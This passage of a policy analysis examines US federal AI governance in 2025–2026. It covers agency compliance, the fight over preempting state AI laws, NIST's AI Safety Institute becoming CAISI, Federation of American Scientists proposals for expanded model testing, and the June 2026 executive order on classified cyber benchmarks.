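Langevin attributes uneven compliance to a lack of capacity. She notes that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025, that many of the AI specialists hired under Biden were still on probation, and that the General Services Administration and Homeland Security cut whole digital teams. Her best example is the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that was still working out how to handle waivers when it published its compliance plan. The explanation works less well for large departments. Langevin says Homeland Security has established, centralised AI governance, but the department generally didn't fill in its risk sections until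 July 2026, months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The problem also predates the 2025 cuts. A 2023 study cited by Langevin found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

In June 2025 Congress was debating the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The House version would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, with exceptions for laws that apply to everyone and laws meant to promote AI. Senate Republicans replaced the ban with a requirement that states stop enforcing their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband funds.

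On 25 June the Federation of American Scientists (2025) urged Congress to reject this. It accepted that a well-crafted federal framework "may ultimately be the right path forward". But it objected to the timing, because blocking state laws before Congress had passed any of its own "would leave a dangerous vacuum" and make the public trust AI even less. FAS added that states can test policies and adapt them to local needs, which matters when the technology changes quickly.

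"Vacuum" is too strong if it means no law would apply. Senator Ted Cruz, who favours national rules, pointed out at a September hearing that consumer protection, contract and negligence law already cover AI, and that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI" (Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026)). The gap would have been in duties specific to AI, such as developers having to assess a powerful model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

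There is a good case for one national rule. A company sells the same model in every state, so if state laws conflict, it must either build different versions or follow the strictest law everywhere. One large state could then set policy for the whole country, and small companies would find compliance hardest. Some risks, such as attacks on national security, are also plainly a federal concern. Kohler (2025) reports in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* that OpenAI used that argument against a California safety bill.

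But these are reasons for Congress to write a national rule, and the provision did not contain one. Kohler's comparison with digital privacy supports FAS's position. Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a federal privacy law, partly because members cannot agree on whether it should override state laws. A supposedly temporary gap in AI law could likewise have lasted for years. Kohler also thinks states have mostly restrained themselves because they compete for investment.

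On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. FAS had wanted it removed, but Republican opposition probably mattered much more. Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus had opposed the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had abandoned a compromise that would have kept a version of it.

Three weeks later, the AI Action Plan revived the idea in another form, directing OMB to work with agencies to limit AI-related funding to states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective. In December 2025 Trump went further, signing an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous, which is close to the condition FAS had opposed in June, and called for a proposal to Congress to create a single national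 framework. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so state AI laws remain enforceable unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### OSTP and the AI Action Plan

OSTP under Kratsios has been involved in most of these decisions. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reports that OMB wrote M-25-21 in close collaboration with OSTP, and Kratsios is also responsible for carrying out the Action Plan. Yet the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) mostly assigns OSTP itself to consult and coordinate. The office is to ask businesses which federal rules hold AI back, write a new strategy for AI research, and bring together companies that make synthetic DNA so that they can share data on suspicious customers. The plan assigns OMB the job of steering money away from states.

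In its inventory campaign, FAS treated OSTP only as a decision-maker. Its press release named OSTP and OMB as the offices with "the ability and authority" to set guidelines, and neither the release nor the letter discussed OSTP's staffing or role. Langevin's 2026 article on government capacity also does not include OSTP among the offices that lost staff.

In an August 2025 article, Venkatasubramanian, Donovan and a third co-author argued that the Action Plan contradicts what the administration was already doing. All three had worked at OSTP under Biden, which gave them inside knowledge and a reason to dislike the new plan. Readers can check two of their examples, on NIST and on research funding, against the plan's text.

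They wrote that NIST was under orders to remove "any considerations of AI bias", along with misinformation and climate change, from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" but does not mention bias there, so NIST could comply and still keep its advice on systems that treat groups unfairly. A cautious agency might well delete more than it has to, but they presented this likely effect as the order itself. They also cited Vice President Vance's Paris speech as evidence that the administration ignored attempts to evaluate AI safety. The plan takes evaluation more seriously than that. It calls for NIST to help develop the science of measuring AI models and to publish guidelines so that agencies can test systems themselves, and it gives CAISI a large part in this work.

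The example about research is more convincing. The plan asks NSF to expand the National AI Research Resource, build secure systems for working with restricted federal data, and invest in AI testbeds and automated laboratories. It provides no funding for this work, and the administration had already asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Senator Tammy Baldwin raised the same objection with Kratsios at the September hearing.

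The administration could argue that it was protecting AI within a smaller budget, since NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes in the week after the plan came out (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*). Institutes in that programme typically receive about $20 million each over five years, so all five together would receive roughly $20 million a year, compared with a proposed cut to NSF of about $5 billion a year.

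The federation's analysis most strongly criticized the funding clause on state laws and a rule that the government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". It argued that such terms were vague enough to mean whatever the administration wanted. The plan defines neither a "burdensome" state law nor an objective model, though it promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The analysis also predicted that the administration would use this discretion to punish states. The December order, with its task force and its threat to broadband money, made that considerably more plausible.

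## NIST and the AI Safety Institute: the renaming and the proposals FAS published

The AI Action Plan gave CAISI much of the government's work on testing AI models. CAISI had about $10 million a year for this work, and NIST had been losing staff since early 2025. FAS asked Congress for more money for NIST's AI work and published several proposals for a much larger effort.

### Staff losses

In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* cited unnamed sources in reporting a plan to dismiss 497 people at NIST, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running its semiconductor programme. The AI Safety Institute had lost its leader earlier that month, and Axios prematurely described it as "gutted". NIST fired 73 probationary employees in early March, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025), but the institute kept working.

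Zhang found more than 700 departures from NIST over the year in the government's personnel data, and the agency shrank by 17%. The 73 firings and about 80 deferred resignations account for little more than a fifth of those departures. NIST completed no formal layoffs, so most of the others presumably resigned, retired or reached the end of a fixed-term post. The totals do not show how many of those who left worked on AI, so they are poor evidence of how many staff CAISI itself lost.

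### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had seemed friendly to NIST. At his confirmation hearing, he said that it "has some of the greatest scientists in the world" and that they understood AI (Fortune, 2025). On 3 June 2025, he announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also said that CAISI would keep AI systems secure by national security standards, which Carvao (2025) called "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion article the next day. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives no example of the institute censoring or regulating anyone.

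The institute's 2024 strategy had been broader. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, it was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The table compares CAISI's duties with that strategy as described in ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) and Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024).

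| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Testing | Advanced models | American and foreign models, including a search for backdoors in foreign ones |
| Guidance | Guidelines for evaluating AI | Guidelines for AI security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
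| Work abroad | A global scientific network on AI safety | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments |

The renamed institute kept its core job, voluntary testing of advanced models, but its remit no longer lists individual rights. The old remit would have covered a model that screens job applicants unfairly, but such a case is hard to fit into the new one.

CAISI's later work fits the new list. In March 2026, the first focus area NIST (2026) listed for CAISI was spreading the use of AI through the American economy. Most of the model assessments NIST lists since the renaming concern two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai. NIST also lists a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute and publications on the statistics of model testing, so the international and scientific work continued.

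The name has since changed again. In September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI's web page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and lists almost the same six duties as before.

### What FAS said in its own name

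FAS had supported the institute before Trump returned to office. In April 2024 it co-led a letter asking Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). In July it and other groups asked the Senate to give the institute a statutory basis.

FAS said less about the staff cuts. Eight groups wrote to Lutnick in March 2025 to warn against downsizing NIST, but FAS was not among the signatories listed in FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*. FAS was working that week on its own letter about AI inventories. It did sign a letter in May, published by Public Knowledge (2025), but that letter asked for $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing. The figure came from the Biden administration's last budget request, because NIST had not yet submitted a new one.

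FAS does not appear to have issued a statement on the renaming. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that often works with FAS, welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's core mission and asked Congress for "sufficient resources and authority", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A week after Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name, Stephenson and colleagues introduced the AI safety fellows' memos by arguing that responsible innovation "runs through safety".

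FAS came closest to taking a position on CAISI in its July 2025 response to the AI Action Plan. It praised the plan for recognising CAISI's role in managing security risks, but warned that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines". It also recommended a fellow's memo it had published, which proposed a larger CAISI, as a way to carry out the plan. This was a stronger endorsement than publication alone, though FAS did not adopt the memo's budget.

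### The plan for CAISI+

The CAISI+ memo proposed a body that would test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deception, assess AI emergencies for the president, and carry out and fund research on keeping AI systems under control.

The emergency role is the most ambitious. A statute would make the director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council (NSC). The director could submit assessments to the President's Daily Brief, contact the National Security Advisor directly, and call emergency meetings of the NSC's senior committees. Cabinet members sit on the most senior of these, so the head of an office inside a standards agency could summon officials several ranks higher. The president could still ignore the director's advice.

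The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates a setup cost of $155–275 million and a yearly cost of $67–155 million for 80 to 150 technical staff. Dividing the low costs by the low headcount and the high costs by the high headcount gives about $840,000 to $1.03 million a year for each technical employee, plus a one-off $1.8–1.9 million each for setup. These sums are far more than salaries because they also cover computing, security, and the policy and support staff, who would make up roughly 25–35% of all staff. With those staff included in the headcount, the yearly cost is about $540,000 to $780,000 per employee.

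The computing required is modest. The fellow used other researchers' estimate that a cluster for evaluating advanced models needs 128 to 512 top-end chips. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000. The gap is plausible because running a finished model takes much less computing than training one. But the estimate is probably too low now, since testing hundreds of AI agents working together takes more computing than questioning a single model.

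Security is the harder problem. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The fellow wanted the core cluster cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by foreign states. Without such a facility, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights. According to the memo, no existing data centre or AI company meets that standard, and meeting it requires new research. The setup estimate is therefore very uncertain, because nobody has yet built such a facility.

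The timetable has the same weakness. In the first six months, officials would borrow classified computing from the Department of Energy's laboratories, begin buying the secure facility and look for initial money. Special hiring powers and the NSC channels would follow by month 12. Between months 12 and 18, CAISI+ would recruit its technical staff and start construction. The fellow wanted full capacity by early 2027, but if work started in mid-2025, construction would begin in the second half of 2026, leaving a few months at best to finish a kind of facility that did not exist.

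One of the memo's main arguments for more money is that CAISI's budget was "roughly one-tenth" of its UK counterpart's. But it compares CAISI's $10 million a year with the UK institute's *initial* funding of £100 million (about $125 million), which is not a yearly figure. If that money was meant to last two years, CAISI had about a sixth as much per year, and if three, about a quarter. The claim could still be right if the UK institute was spending around $100 million a year by 2025, but the memo gives no yearly figure for it. CAISI's $10 million was also a limit on what NIST could spend on the institute, according to Public Knowledge's letter, and did not cover all of NIST's AI work.

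Even with more money, CAISI+ would have no legal right to see companies' models. The memo proposes only that the White House study whether the government needs powers to demand access, collect incident reports or issue subpoenas. Without such powers, CAISI+ would depend on companies' consent, and a company worried about an unflattering result could delay or withhold a model. The fellow seems to have judged that an administration hostile to regulation would pay for capacity sooner than it would accept new legal powers. That was a reasonable political judgement, but it leaves the proposed emergency body weakest when a developer does not cooperate.

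### A laboratory outside the civil service

A second Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department, set up as a federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for such a centre under a long-term agreement, but a university, nonprofit or other outside organisation runs it. Caltech, for example, manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The staff are not civil servants, so the centre can hire faster and pay more than an agency can. It could also let researchers publish freely, which many cannot do in industry.

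According to the memo, a pilot with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the full laboratory to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is roughly $186,000 per person, including overheads, against more than half a million in the CAISI+ plan. The main reason for creating the laboratory was to pay close to AI company rates, but it could not do that for many people on such a budget and would need either far fewer staff or far more money.

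The obvious objection is that a new centre would duplicate existing ones, and federal rules require Commerce to address this before creating it. The memo argues that the existing centres work on defence, cybersecurity or scientific discovery, while Commerce needs general testing of AI models for standards, exports and security. That distinction is fair, but the October 2026 memo that FAS published on Executive Order 14409 relies on several of those centres, including the Software Engineering Institute, to test advanced models for cyber capabilities, so they could do at least part of the laboratory's work.

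The laboratory could not replace CAISI either, because the rules also require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. It would still be subject to political direction, since Commerce would choose what it studied and would renew its agreement at least every five years. A panel of experts cited in the memo thought that sponsors should set research objectives and leave the methods to the laboratory. That would protect the quality of a test, but Commerce would still decide whether to run it.

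FAS's older idea was a NIST Foundation, a charity that Congress would authorise to raise private money for the agency. FAS's *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposes modelling it on the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion for public health programmes since 1995. A NIST version could pay for fellowships, prizes and quick tests of new AI models. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* (Langevin, 2024) notes that FAS endorsed a bill to create one. The Stack's *Improve privacy standards to fuel AI adoption, US scientists tell government* reports that FAS raised the idea again in its 2025 advice to the White House.

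Donors could buy influence over the foundation's work. The foundation memo cites allegations that the National Football League tried to influence who would receive money it had given for brain injury research. AI companies would be natural donors to a body that pays for testing their products. FAS proposed naming all donors and giving them no say over projects. That would help, but the foundation would still have reason to avoid displeasing donors whose money it needed the next year.

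### Money and legal status in 2026

Congress did not fund anything like CAISI+. For fiscal 2026 it gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to an April 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations. The organisations asked for an increase. FAS did not sign the letter, though it had signed similar ones in 2024 and 2025.

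The administration then requested $853 million for NIST in fiscal 2027. The American Physical Society's *Letter from APS leadership* (Marston and Bagger, 2026) puts this at 28% below NIST's base budget for 2026. That implies a base of about $1.2 billion, which must exclude a good part of the $1.85 billion.

CAISI also seems to lack a founding statute. By mid-2025, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced bills to provide one, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would give CAISI the authority to license private organisations to monitor the most powerful models, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Those organisations would report dangerous systems to federal and state attorneys general, who could go to court.

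Meanwhile, CAISI gained access to more models despite its flat budget. By early June 2026 it had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This counts against the fear that companies would stop cooperating with a weakened office. But CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. A secretary could also use that power to narrow the terms of testing.

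### Executive Order 14409 and the Anthropic dispute

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, assigned the most sensitive AI testing to agencies other than NIST. It directs the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, NIST is only one of the agencies consulted.

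This arrangement is defensible because the NSA knows far more than NIST about cyberattacks, and publishing the benchmark could show attackers what to look for. Lutnick's list of duties had also limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations. A researcher quoted by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called the classified benchmarks part of an important step towards a more systematic approach. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that outsiders cannot learn how the NSA reached its conclusions.

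A dispute that same month showed why this matters. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic denied that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous and pointed out that rival models could do the same. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* said the government showed almost none of its evidence and complained that there was "no neutral way to settle it".

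CAISI seems to have had no visible part in the decision, although it belongs to the same department and exists to test such models. Commerce used a power that NIST does not administer. CAISI may have advised in private, but the public saw no technical assessment from it.

In October, Trump moved AI policy further towards the intelligence agencies by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

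### FAS's autumn memos

The October memo on the executive order proposes that federally funded research centres test models against the classified benchmark and report whether each one exceeds it. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on the government's approval system for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and an agency then decides whether to accept the risk.

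The memo estimates a cost of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. Even the lowest figure, $20 million, is twice CAISI's whole budget. The memo rejects CAISI for the job partly because it has too little money and staff to test that many models within 30 days, and partly because it is not a national security agency.

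The proposal deals better with conflicts of interest involving AI companies than with those involving the Department of Defense. The centres take no money from AI companies, so they have little reason to please them. But they would work under contract to the department, which also contains the NSA, and the memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". A written record from outside the NSA would make mistakes easier to catch, though mostly for people with security clearances. NIST would have the smaller, public job of writing the criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

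A September FAS memo proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund private auditors of AI systems and assign them to audits, so that companies could not pick their own. FAS also argued in a blog post that month that voluntary commitments were never meant to be permanent. The CAISI+ memo had left legal powers for later study.

Legal powers would not make up for a small budget, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI to test models before release but lets developers release them if CAISI misses a deadline. Under that rule, an understaffed CAISI would delay a dangerous model by a few weeks and then have to let it through.
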